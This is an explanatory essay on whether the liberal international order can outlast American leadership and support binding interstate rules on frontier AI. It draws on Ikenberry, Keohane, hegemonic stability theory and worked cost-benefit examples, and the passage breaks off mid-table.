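# Can the liberal rules-based order outlast American leadership, and could it support binding rules on advanced AI?

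## What the liberal rules-based order is, and what AI rules would ask of it

The liberal international order is the set of alliances, institutions and rules that the United States led in building after the Second World War. The best known are the military alliance NATO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the trade regime that became the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. For most of the eighty years since the war, American governments carried a large share of the costs, and most other members followed their lead. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has turned against much of this order, and scholars and politicians disagree about how much of it can survive without American support. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the disagreement more pressing, because any rules between states on the most dangerous systems would need some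 international order to support them.

An international order is the settled rules and institutions by which states deal with one another. The term is descriptive, not approving, so it also covers a world in which a few great powers establish spheres of influence and stay out of each other's. An order is rules-based when agreed rules limit what states do. It need not be liberal or led by the United States.

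The liberal order has more content. Chatham House, a London policy institute, defined it in March 2025 by its members' shared commitments to democracy and the rule of law, to open trade, and to "institutionalized multilateralism", which means cooperating through standing bodies with many members rather than through bilateral deals. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), by the former White House official Philip Gordon, starts with the American alliances, followed by the institutions, the trade and the norms. In both accounts, the United States is the hegemon, a state strong enough and willing to set and uphold an order's main rules.

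### Three things under one name

Some of the disagreement over whether "the order" is dead comes from people using the phrase for different things. John Ikenberry, a Princeton political scientist best known for the theory that a strong state gains by binding itself to rules, distinguished three meanings in Maben's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), a February interview. They are American power, the Western liberal order that the United States built around itself, and a wider rules-based order, which he described as tied "as much to the United Nations as it is to the United States".

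American power is one state's ability to use its economy, armed forces and currency to uphold rules or ignore them. The Western liberal order is more like a club, made up mostly of democracies that trade with and defend one another. The wider order is based on the UN Charter of 1945, which now binds 193 states, nearly every one in the world. In *What comes after America's retreat?*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2026) treats as most important the articles that make members legally equal, require them to settle disputes peacefully, and forbid the threat or use of force except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

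A state can belong to one of these orders and reject another. China is the clearest example, and the most important one for AI. In the Chatham House paper, M. Taylor Fravel writes that China puts the United Nations at the centre of its multilateral diplomacy, prizes sovereignty and non-intervention, and rejects what it sees as Washington's habit of imposing values on others. Ikenberry told Maben that China also remains committed to the multilateral trading system, out of self-interest and without embracing liberal democracy. So Beijing wants less American power and sees little value in the liberal part of the Western order, but it has a considerable stake in the UN order.

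It is harder to say how far each of the three can exist without the others. Ikenberry can imagine a liberal order without an American hegemon, but he concedes that the order has worked best when a powerful state saw its own interest in sustaining it. Skidelsky puts more weight on such a state. He gives two reasons why states keep treaties even though no world government exists to enforce them. One is that commitments make relations more predictable, so states often honour them voluntarily. The other, which he considers crucial, is a leading power "able and willing" to enforce the rules when states don't.

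### Capacity and will

A state may stop leading because it loses the capacity, as Britain did when two world wars drained its resources, or because it is no longer willing to lead even though it still has the means.

The United States is strong on most measures of capacity. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives the IMF's October 2026 forecasts of output at market exchange rates, from which the table's shares at those rates are calculated. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* gives shares at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The military figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026).

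| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates, 2026 | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| Output at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% (estimate) |

The two measures of output put different countries ahead. Market exchange rates are the better guide to what a state can buy abroad or withhold from others, and purchasing power parity is the better guide to what it can build and staff at home. The first is probably more relevant to the rewards and penalties a leading state can use, and by that measure the United States has hardly declined. Gordon puts its share of world output at 26 percent, the highest in nearly two decades and about the same as when Ronald Reagan left office. He adds that nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar, which gives Washington broad power to impose sanctions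 and freeze assets. Gordon wants the next president to restore American leadership, so he has a reason to conclude that the country still has the means to lead, but the IMF's data support his claim about output.

Military spending is a weaker counter-example than it first appears, because the 2025 drop in the American share of the world total came partly from a choice about what to fund. According to SIPRI, that share has declined steadily since 2020 and fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2025 alone. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. Other countries' rearmament explains part of the decline, but American spending also fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year (SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor). SIPRI's Nan Tian told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that the fall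 in American spending is likely to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

The change in will is easier to document because the people in charge announced it. On 15 January 2025 Marco Rubio, Donald Trump's nominee for secretary of state, acknowledged to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the order built after 1945 had "served us well" for decades (*SFRC Confirmation Hearing Opening Remarks*, 2025). But he argued that after the Cold War American leaders began to serve the "liberal world order" instead of the national interest, while every other country kept serving its own. He said that free trade had hollowed out American industry, and that China had taken the benefits of membership and ignored the obligations. He concluded that the postwar order was "not just obsolete" but "a weapon being used against us".

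Rubio called the United States the wealthiest and most powerful nation on earth, so he was not claiming that it was exhausted, though he added that its wealth had never been unlimited. He also denied being an isolationist and wanted an America that engages with the world and puts its own core interests first. A year later, Ikenberry told Maben that the administration was actively trying to dismantle the system. That goes beyond Rubio's text, but Ikenberry was also judging a year of conduct, including withdrawals from international bodies.

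Skidelsky would not separate means from will so sharply. In his view, hegemony always exhausts itself because the leader's commitments outgrow its resources. His main evidence is that foreigners have long accepted dollars in return for goods, which let the United States finance both its alliances and fifty years of trade deficits but kept its currency overvalued and eroded American manufacturing. The national totals do not show a country running out of resources, but they also would not show which Americans bore the burden, and the Chatham House account supports Skidelsky on that point. Voters seem to have lost patience with the burdens of leadership long before the government reached its financial limits. The consensus behind American leadership was weakening well before Trump, over the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, over the factory jobs that many Americans believed they had lost to free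 trade, and then over the financial crisis of 2008. By 2016 both main presidential candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that Barack Obama's government had negotiated.

American leadership is weakening mainly because the United States is less willing to lead. But China's output also grew from $1.3 trillion in 2001, when it joined the WTO, to $18 trillion in 2023, so even under a willing future president the United States can no longer expect to set rules for everyone by itself.

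Another difference between lost will and lost capacity is that an election can restore will. No election could have restored Britain's position in 1945, but an American election could restore much of Washington's support for the order, and the next one could remove it again. Gordon, who hopes for a restoration, admits that allies will always know a return to Trump's foreign policy is one election away. Anyone drafting a rule meant to last for decades has to plan for these reversals.

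### Carney's useful fiction

A year after Rubio's testimony, the prime minister of Canada, one of America's closest allies, gave his own account of the order. In *Davos 2026* (2026), an address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Mark Carney borrowed a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel about a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his window each morning. Neither he nor anyone else believes it, but the system lasts because everybody keeps up the display. Carney said that Canada and countries like it had done the same with the rules-based order.

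Carney called the story of that order "partially false" because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, governments enforced trade rules unevenly, and international law applied with varying rigour depending on who was accused. He also called the fiction "useful" because American hegemony helped to provide public goods such as open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes. All states benefit from public goods, whether or not they helped to pay for them. Carney said this bargain no longer works now that great powers use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and he called the moment "a rupture, not a transition".

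Exactly what was false is debatable. Skidelsky's *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies* (2026) argues that the deepest falsehood was the idea that the rules enforced themselves, a fiction that was useful because it hid how much the free world, and Europe above all, depended on the United States. A reply published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the greengrocer comparison on the grounds that the shopkeeper never believed his sign, whereas supporters of a rules-based order did and still do believe in it, and always knew it was unfinished. That seems fair as a point about sincerity, but it doesn't answer Carney's complaint, because a rule that people sincerely believe in can still fail to bind the strongest state.

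The three meanings above show that Carney and Rubio were discarding different things. Rubio wanted to keep American power and drop the order around it. Carney said the old order was not coming back, but he also said Canada's fixed commitments included sovereignty, territorial integrity and the ban on force except where the UN Charter allows it. He wanted middle powers, which have influence but cannot set the terms of an order alone, to maintain the rules through coalitions that change from issue to issue.

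### Why AI raises the question

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, comes almost entirely from companies in the United States and China, and no other country is close to either. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports the IMF's finding that the two countries account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Imports are a rough measure of this concentration because they leave out the chips that each country makes for itself. Chatham House judged the United States to be ahead in 2025 but noted China's rapid advances, and the gap in computing power between the two remains wide.

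The risks of advanced AI cross borders. A system that can break into a bank's network can do so in any country, and if thieves copy a trained model's files or its owner publishes them, no government can recall them. Most of the world therefore has a stake in how the United States and China supervise a small number of firms, but no say in how they do it. In his only sentence on AI at Davos, Carney said Canada is cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it will not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres. Such a coalition may secure its members access to AI or some bargaining power, but it cannot limit what firms in California or Beijing build unless the US or Chinese government joins.

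### What a binding rule would need

A binding rule is an obligation that a state accepts in law. A company's promise to test its models is not a binding rule, nor is a declaration of principles that governments sign and may later disregard. To restrain frontier AI, a binding rule would need an agreed limit, the right parties, verification and consequences for breach.

The limit has to be definite enough that the parties can tell when it has been broken. "AI must be safe" is too vague for that. A ban on training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, unless inspectors have approved the run, would be definite enough, whether or not it is wise. But the technology changes quickly, so a threshold that identifies dangerous systems one year may catch harmless ones, or miss dangerous ones, a few years later. The parties would need a way to revise it without negotiating a new treaty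 each time.

The parties to binding AI rules must include the home state of every frontier developer, because a strict limit in one country does little if a firm in another builds the same system. Economists call a good "weakest-link" when its level depends on the state that contributes least, and protection from a dangerous technology is often such a good. A trade agreement, by contrast, can benefit its members even if other states stay out. The first two of the three things people call "the order" would have trouble meeting this requirement. American power could impose a limit on many states but not on China, and the Western club does not include China. The UN order includes both the United States and China, but each has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can veto any attempt to enforce a rule against it.

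Verification means that each party can check on the others. Rubio's charge that China took the benefits of membership and ignored the duties shows why a treaty based on trust would have little chance in Washington. Fravel's account of how hostile the United States looks from Beijing suggests that such a treaty would have no better chance there. Inspectors would have to learn enough about chips, data centres and training runs to detect cheating, without learning the commercial and military secrets that both sides guard.

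The older order helps least with penalizing breaches. The United States has an unmatched power to punish other states through the dollar and its markets, and no country has comparable power over the United States. Skidelsky observes that the hegemon always kept the discretion to break the law when it chose. Other countries could tolerate that over tariffs because they still benefited from the rest of the trading system. Under an AI rule, the same exemption would cover the state whose firms build the most capable systems, leaving little of the limit. Between two powers of roughly similar weight, the most likely penalty is reciprocity, meaning that if one side breaks the limit, the other stops observing it. Reciprocity doesn't require a hegemon, but it does require both governments to prefer an effective limit to a race, and each to discover a breach before the other has gained much from it.

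## Ikenberry's argument that a strong state gains by binding itself

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is the best-known argument that a state can gain by accepting rules it is strong enough to ignore. He argues that a dominant state can give up some of its freedom of action in return for the consent of weaker states, and that the institutions set up under this bargain will go on serving its interests after its power has faded. If he is right, American leaders after 1945 built an order that could outlast American leadership, and they did so largely out of self-interest.

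### The bargain, step by step

Ikenberry starts at the end of a major war that has destroyed the old rules and left one state far stronger than the rest, with what he calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the others, using its strength to win every dispute. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can use its advantage, while it lasts, to build an order that the others will support willingly.

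The weaker states know that the winner has these options, and they fear being exploited or left alone with a dangerous neighbour. As long as they have those fears, they have good reason to arm themselves, look for other allies and resist the winner's plans. The winner may still get its way, but it has to make new threats or offer new rewards each time.

The leading state offers to limit its own use of power, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, if the other states accept its lead and commit themselves to an order that suits it. The leader gives up some immediate gains, while the weaker states give up the chance to wait for it to decline and then bargain for better terms. Ikenberry admits that the weaker states' consent is puzzling, since it ties them more closely to the state they fear. He argues that a large gap in power makes protection against domination and abandonment more valuable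 to them and gives the leader more to offer. A good time to strike the bargain is therefore when power is very unequal.

A strong state's promise of restraint gives other states little assurance by itself, because the strong state can usually break it. Institutions are supposed to solve this problem. An alliance with regular consultations gives weaker members a say before the leader acts, and written rules make a breach easier to see. Ikenberry (2022), in *Why American Power Endures*, adds that bases and troops stationed abroad reassure allies because a government can't remove them overnight. He also argues that many countries in Europe and East Asia now worry more about American abandonment than domination.

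Lock-in follows once the institutions exist, because people arrange their affairs around them. Exporters invest in production for foreign markets and lobby to keep those markets open, and armed forces plan on the assumption that their allies will turn up. Each year it becomes harder to switch to a different arrangement. Robert Keohane and other theorists had mostly treated institutions as contracts that help states share information and catch cheats. Ikenberry treats them as a means of political control as well, because a leading state can use them to hold others to a settlement that favours it long after it could no longer impose that settlement by force. He acknowledges that the control was unequal, writing that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible.

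### Three types of order

Ikenberry classifies international orders by what restrains powerful states. In a balance-of-power order, rival states and alliances check one another. Alliances change as threats change, and governments avoid institutions that would limit their freedom to act. In a hegemonic order, one dominant state organises the others through rewards and threats. Robert Gilpin, the realist most closely associated with this view, held that such an order reflects the distribution of power and eventually breaks down when that distribution shifts. In a constitutional order, agreed institutions limit what any state can gain from being strong.

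The word "constitutional" comes from a comparison with domestic politics. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it can't abolish the next election or confiscate its opponents' property. The losers can accept defeat because they know their losses are limited and temporary. In Ikenberry's phrase, a constitution limits "the returns to power". Under equivalent rules between states, a country that falls behind its neighbours doesn't have to fear that they will turn a temporary lead into permanent control.

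The pure constitutional order is an ideal type, and Ikenberry says that none of the settlements he studies (1815, 1919 and 1945) fully matches it. The order among the industrial democracies after 1945 comes closest, but it also has a hegemon at its centre. In the 2022 essay he calls it hierarchical, with liberal characteristics. This mixture makes it hard to tell whether the order can outlast American leadership. Cooperation should weaken without Washington's rewards and threats to the extent that it depended on them, but it could continue to the extent that states cooperated because the rules protected them. Both motives were present for decades, and observers had no good way to measure them separately while the United States was still rewarding and threatening other states.

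### Why democracies are supposed to bind themselves better

Ikenberry thinks democracies make more credible promises than autocracies. Foreign governments can follow their debates, see a change of policy coming and argue against it in the capital, which he calls "voice opportunities". Decisions also have to go through many people, which should make sudden reversals harder. An autocrat's promise depends much more on one person's will. Ikenberry gives the example of Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose personal and eccentric foreign policy made it hard for the powers to bind themselves to a general security guarantee in 1815.

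This part of the theory is discouraging for AI rules, because a limit on AI that includes China can't depend on the democratic openness that Ikenberry considers the best source of trust. He doesn't say that agreement with autocracies is impossible, and he finds traces of constitutional order even in the settlement of 1815. But inspectors and technical checks would have to provide much of the assurance that democracies get from watching each other govern.

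His main evidence is what happened after the Cold War. Many realists expected NATO to weaken without the Soviet threat, or Europe and Japan to form a counterweight to the United States. Neither had happened by the time the book appeared. Ikenberry also argues that Western institutions made it easier for Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, by making the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

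The evidence is weaker than it looks for predicting what follows American decline, because the United States did not decline in the 1990s. By Ikenberry's own account, it led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading state had in three centuries. The order's survival after losing its main enemy therefore did not show whether it could outlast American leadership. The calm also had a simpler explanation, which Ikenberry attributes to the political scientist William Wohlforth: American power was so great that balancing against it would have been useless. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that binding institutions effectively limit a hegemon.

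The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave that doubt some support. In his 2022 essay, Ikenberry calls the war a disastrous case of the United States undermining its own order, and says that Washington has often broken the bargain. He points out that most democracies still had reasons to stay with the United States instead of balancing against it. That seems right, but it supports only the smaller claim that the institutions survived the invasion, since they did not stop the United States from carrying it out. The theory also leaves open how many such breaches partners will tolerate before they stop believing in the restraint.

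### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dominant state expects to stay strong for ten years and then be weaker for twenty. If it accepts no limits, it gains 10 a year while it is strong and 3 a year afterwards, when other states have no reason to defer to it. If it binds itself at the start, it gains 7 a year throughout, because other states keep cooperating.

| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–30 | Simple total | Total with a discount factor of 0.9 |
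|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained | 10 a year | 3 a year | 160 | about 74 |
| Bound | 7 a year | 7 a year | 210 | about 67 |

Suppose a leading state that restrains itself gives up 3 units of benefit a year for ten years, then gains an extra 4 a year for twenty. It gives up 30 in total and gains 80, so a patient government should accept the restraint.

Most governments are not that patient. A discount factor of 0.9 means that each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before it, with the first year at full value. By year 11, a gain of 10 counts for only about 3.5. At this discount factor, the early sacrifices are worth about 19.5 and the later gains only about 12.3, so the leader refuses. The two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.933, where a benefit ten years away counts for half as much as one today. At 0.95, the bargain is worthwhile, by about 110 to 103.

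A president in office for the first four years sees only a loss of 12. The bargain therefore requires leaders who care about what their successors will inherit, or institutions that make them act as if they did.

It also requires successors who keep the promise. Suppose the more patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.95, faces some chance that a new government abandons the agreement at the start of year 11, after which the country earns 3 a year. A chance of about 22 percent is enough to eliminate the advantage of restraint, because the leader would already have made its sacrifices and might never receive the reward.

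The partners can make the same calculation. If they expect a later government to break the bargain, they will hedge from the beginning by building their own weapons, finding other suppliers and conceding less. If their hedging cuts the bound leader's return from 7 a year to 5, its total over thirty years is 150, less than the 160 it could earn without limits. Even a leader with unlimited patience that fully intends to keep its word then has no reason to offer restraint, so distrust alone can prevent the bargain.

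It is odd for a later government to break the agreement, because in the lean years a breach leaves the country worse off by 4 a year. The government may reject the figures, as Rubio in effect did in his Senate testimony. He thought the country was earning less inside the bargain than it could earn outside it. Or the lean years may not have started. American economic power has hardly declined, and in the example a leader that is still strong gains 3 a year by breaking its word. Ikenberry's argument is about a leader that loses power and is then glad of the rules it made earlier, but the United States turned against many of those rules while it was still the strongest state.

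When the example is applied to AI, the result depends heavily on how long the leader expects its lead to last. A government that believes the first country to build very advanced AI will stay ahead for good expects no lean years, so it values going without limits at 300 and accepting them at 210, and it refuses any limit. If it expects rivals to catch up after three years instead of ten, restraint is worth more even at a discount factor of 0.9, by about 67 to 48. The example leaves out the danger of the technology itself, which could give a government reason to accept limits however long its lead. Still, it suggests that arguments over whether an AI lead is permanent will strongly affect whether the leading state negotiates.

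### From the rise of China to three worlds

Ikenberry's confidence in lock-in has held up better than his expectations about who would threaten the order. In "The Rise of China and the Future of the West", a 2008 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he accepted that American predominance would end but argued that China would face an order that was easy to join and hard to overturn. He advised Washington to strengthen the rules while it still had the power to shape them. This is the same bargain he described in *After Victory*, except that there the leading state makes it after winning a major war.

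Ikenberry was less sure what would replace American leadership. *Liberal Internationalism 3.0* (2009) distinguishes three versions of liberal order: Woodrow Wilson's, the American-led version of the Cold War, and a post-hegemonic version that had only partly appeared. *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) helps explain why the third was slow to arrive. Its opening chapter, *Crisis of the Old Order*, describes the United States as providing "services" to other states, chiefly security and a commitment to stability and open markets. An essay on the same themes in Democracy Journal says that America and liberal order "became fused" after the Second World War, though not entirely on purpose. When one country provides these services, its withdrawal leaves a gap even if other states still support the rules.

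In 2011, Ikenberry nevertheless saw the crisis as a dispute over who should have authority in the order, not over whether openness and rules were worth keeping. He opened *The Future of the Liberal World Order*, an essay from the same year, by saying that wealth and power were undoubtedly moving to the East and the South. But he did not expect the rising states to attack the system. In a 2014 reply to the writer Walter Russell Mead, excerpted by the Rising Powers Initiative, he called China and Russia "part-time spoilers at best", too dependent on the world economy to want to wreck it.

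After Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Trump, Deudney and Ikenberry acknowledged in *Liberal World* that the order's leading patrons were undermining their own system, though they still judged it resilient. In *The end of liberal international order?*, Ikenberry (2018) blamed the trouble partly on the order's own success. After the Cold War it had spread well beyond the Western group whose bargains had held it together, and its members agreed less clearly on its purpose. *Reflections on After Victory*, his essay looking back at the book, describes the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the postwar order. By 2019 he had also conceded that he first overstated the case for continuity after the Cold War.

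Ikenberry still expected the order to last. His fullest case for this, *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (2018), separates the order from American hegemony, with which it had "become fused". Realists such as Gilpin treat international order as a product of concentrated power. Ikenberry replies that it is a large collection of rules, some of them centuries older than American power and most of them negotiated. States choose which rules to accept. The United States, for example, never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention or the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Rising states mostly want more votes and influence inside the institutions, which they can use to their own advantage, for instance by bringing a case at the WTO when they face trade discrimination. He concluded that openness, rules and multilateral cooperation were "deeply rooted and likely to persist" even if American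 hegemony was not.

This explains well why the order as a whole doesn't depend on one country, but it is less helpful when a particular rule must bind everyone. A treaty on the law of the sea can work reasonably well without American ratification, but a limit on frontier AI could not.

*A World Safe for Democracy* (2020) gave liberal internationalism a more modest purpose. Ikenberry argued that its central aim over two centuries had been to create conditions in which democracies could survive and govern themselves well, which does not require other countries to become democracies. Two years later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he again linked the order to American power. *Why American Power Endures* argues that the United States "has not truly declined", because so many countries have a stake in keeping it involved. It had more than sixty security partnerships, while China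 had only a few. Ikenberry had argued in 2001 that institutions could protect a leading state's interests after its decline, but he now argued that they could help prevent the decline. He discussed American polarisation openly but put more weight on the country's ability to admit and correct its mistakes.

Ikenberry (2024) is more cautious in *Three Worlds*. He divides the world into a global West led by the United States and Europe, a global East led by China and Russia, and a looser global South in which India and Brazil are prominent. He argues that none of them will win and that nothing like the liberal moment of the 1990s is likely to return. The rivalry could still do some good if the West and the East compete for the South's support by supplying public goods such as clean energy and development aid. All three also have an interest in some common principles, including sovereignty and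 non-intervention.

Ikenberry's own evidence shows that agreeing on a rule may require little sacrifice from states, since they may leave others to bear the burden of enforcing it. In March 2022, 141 states voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and later that year 143 rejected Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory. Many of the same governments refused to join the sanctions, which would have hurt their economies.

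### The interview of February 2026

Maben asked Ikenberry whether a structural collapse of global rules and the liberal order had become more likely, and he said it had. But he called the order's institutions "very hard to kill". A president needs an act of Congress to take the United States out of NATO. Other bodies would continue after an American departure with less money, fewer members or more Chinese influence, and a later administration could rejoin them. Until then, he thought, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Western European countries could help sustain them, because these states have their own interest in the institutions' survival.

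Survival in this sense is a weaker outcome than the lock-in of *After Victory*. Ikenberry told Maben that Trump could "hollow out" NATO without leaving it. An alliance deters attack only if its members and its enemies expect the strongest member to fight, and no statute can guarantee that expectation. An organisation that keeps its charter and staff may give a future government something to rebuild, but the restraint that made weaker states willing to join may no longer be in place. The middle powers can pay for a secretariat much more easily than they can replace an American security guarantee, and Ikenberry still considers a powerful state's support the ideal condition for the order's success.

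In the interview, Ikenberry most clearly revises his predictions of 2018. He had found it hard to imagine a single great crisis that would open the order's rules to remaking, and had expected continuity and gradual adaptation. He now thought collapse more likely. His optimism of 2022 also looks dated, since the foreign demand for American leadership that he described did not stop an American government from giving much of it up. He had already dropped his view of China and Russia as mere part-time spoilers in his essays of 2022 and 2024. He still doubts that China could replace the United States as leader. He told Maben that Xi Jinping's concern with regime security comes at the expense of the rule of law and the independent courts that international leadership requires, and that democracies such as India and Brazil may look for a "third way" between Washington and Beijing.

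The most important change for the theory concerns democracy. In 2001 the open American political system was a reason to trust American promises. In 2026 Ikenberry said that polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments, and that other governments now know a president like Trump can return, because he already has. This is the case in the worked example where partners hedge against a future breach, and the example's thirty years include at least seven presidential elections. Ikenberry's remedy is for Congress to reclaim its role in tariffs and security and to reduce what a president can do by executive order. The United States would have to restrain its own presidents before other countries could rely on its promises. Without such changes, he warned, a Democratic president who tried to restore American leadership might have only four or eight years before an "America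 First" party returned.

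## Whether cooperation can continue without a dominant state

If American support for the order can disappear for four or eight years at a time, it matters how much of the order other states can maintain in the meantime. Hegemonic stability theory, which economists and political scientists developed in the 1970s, is discouraging on this point. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) defines it as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. A regime is the set of rules and shared expectations that governments accept in one area, such as trade or money. On this view, regimes should decay when the dominant state weakens or withdraws.

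### Why one state might pay for everyone

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the best-known case that a world economy in trouble needs a country to keep its markets open, go on lending abroad and supply cash in a panic. He argued that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer do this and the United States would not.

Cooperation without a dominant state is difficult because economic stability is a public good. Suppose that keeping world markets open costs 10 units and brings a typical country a benefit of 3. No such country will pay the 10 alone, and each would rather wait for someone else to pay, so the markets close even if their combined benefits far exceed the cost. Now add one country so large that its own benefit is 12. It will pay the full cost because it still gains 2, and the others get their 3 for nothing.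 *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) summarises the theory in much the same way, explaining that the hegemon pays because its own share of the benefit exceeds the total cost.

Small countries benefit from this arrangement. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a harsher one, in which the dominant state writes rules that suit it, enforces them and makes others share the cost. Its dominance grows more expensive to maintain while other states catch up. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva notes that Gilpin also thought a rising power's acceptance of an order depends partly on its status within it.

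Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the dominant state pays for the order, from a "coercive" strand, in which it compels others to cooperate. If the United States mostly paid for the American order, a group of willing states could take over by paying instead. If it mostly compelled others, its successors would need the power to do the same, and Canada, Japan and the European Union have no such power over Washington or Beijing.

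Webb and Krasner, in *Hegemonic stability theory*, describe another version of the theory, which puts security first. A dominant state can promote open trade without endangering itself. Two states of similar strength have more reason to worry that a deal will help the rival more, even when both would gain from it. The United States and China are closer to this second case on AI.

The evidence for all these versions is thin. The theory is based mainly on two periods of fairly open trade, one under British leadership in the nineteenth century and one under American leadership after 1945. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of dominance from those of other conditions at the time.

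### Keohane's reply

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* (1984) when American predominance already seemed to be ending. He accepted that the United States had built the main economic regimes after the Second World War, but denied that they had to decay along with its power. He assumed, as realists do, that governments are selfish and calculating, so his argument doesn't depend on goodwill.

Keohane began by asking why governments fail to make agreements that would benefit all of them. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that under certain conditions people will bargain their way to an efficient result without an authority over them. In Keohane's example, soot from a paint factory ruins the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry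 can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both will be better off.

The Coase theorem requires clear legal rights, perfect information and zero transaction costs. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane argued that governments build regimes because they need a substitute for them.

A regime makes bargaining easier by giving governments a regular place to meet, a secretariat, and general rules that they don't have to renegotiate for every tariff. The same negotiators handle many related issues, so a country can give way on one in return for something on another.

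A regime also supplies information. Keohane borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones and offer low prices for all of them, so owners of good cars don't sell. Similarly, a government that can't judge whether another will keep its word may turn down a deal that would have helped both. Under a regime, governments have agreed standards for judging each other's conduct, and their officials talk often enough to learn what the others are likely to do. Like Ikenberry, Keohane thought open governments find it easier to win trust. If so, any government that treats its leading AI laboratories as military secrets would be at a disadvantage.

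Reputation matters because governments expect to deal with each other again. Keohane imagined a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want import quotas that break the trade rules. If it considered only nuts and bolts, it would agree. But it also wants to sell semiconductors abroad, and countries that see it break one commitment will offer less in return for its next one. Keohane thought formal penalties too unreliable to maintain a regime by themselves. By the time he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success.

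The 1970s gave his argument some support. The United States broke the postwar monetary rules in August 1971, and both it and Europe became more protectionist in steel and textiles. Yet the volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and the main organisations survived. This is decent evidence that regimes can outlive a leader's relative decline, but weaker evidence that they can survive a leader turning against them, since American governments in those years bent the rules but mostly wanted the system to continue. A bad reputation does little harm to a government that doesn't want more agreements of that kind, and an administration that regards existing agreements as a trap, as Rubio did, will not worry much about it.

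### Why new rules are harder

Keohane's theory gives less reason for optimism about AI than about trade, because he also argued that regimes are "easier to maintain than they are to create". The mistrust and difficulty of bargaining that make a regime useful also make it hard to set up. Once it exists, its members have already overcome most of these obstacles and know more about each other than they did at the start.

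Keohane found a parallel in Oliver Williamson's work on firms that collude. Williamson's model has two stable levels of cooperation, one high and one low. A group needs much better circumstances to reach the high level from the low one than to stay at the high level. Keohane added that if regimes took no effort to build, governments would hardly need them, since they could make a fresh agreement whenever a problem came up. Because regimes are hard to build, governments hold on to imperfect ones.

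A government may have good reason to stay in the WTO even if it would never agree to found it today. That reason doesn't apply to frontier AI, where states have no existing binding limit to preserve.

Carvalho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of trade. In each period the largest economy decides whether trade will run on rules or on power. Existing rules cost little to keep but a lot to restore after a lapse. A leading country that falls short of hegemony would gain in the short run by scrapping the rules. It may keep them anyway, because it expects to lose first place one day and doesn't want its successor to exploit it. But in the basic model, only a hegemon will pay to create the rules in the first place.

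The hopeful half of the result holds only under strict conditions. Leaders must be patient, and leadership must change hands often enough for them to fear losing it. The cost of rebuilding the rules must also be moderate, because leaders drop the rules whenever it suits them if the cost is very low, and nobody builds them if it is very high. Cooperation is harder still with two leading countries of similar weight, since each is tempted to exploit its market power and, if one country can maintain the rules alone, to leave that work to the other. The model is about tariffs and assumes much of what large countries want, so it can't predict what will happen with AI. Still, two leading states with no inherited rules is about the least favourable starting point for cooperation in the model.

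Keohane described two ways states could still create a regime without a hegemon. A sudden crisis can push them to do it, as he thought the oil shock of the 1970s did with the International Energy Agency. New regimes also tend to grow out of old ones, because governments that have worked together on one subject trust each other somewhat more on the next. Waiting for a crisis is risky when the rule is meant to prevent one. The second route looks easier for the Western democracies, which have many joint institutions, than for the United States and China.

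### A small group in place of a hegemon

Hegemonic stability theory assumes that states can't act together to supply a public good. Snidal rejected this assumption. He argued that if several large states can share the cost, dominance by a single state is only a special case, and a hegemon's decline may even lead to better results. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his defence of this conclusion was ill-founded but supported the conclusion with a different model.

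Suppose each of ten equal states can give up 10 units to contribute to a public good, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 3 units.

| Number of contributors | Net gain of each contributor | Gain of each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
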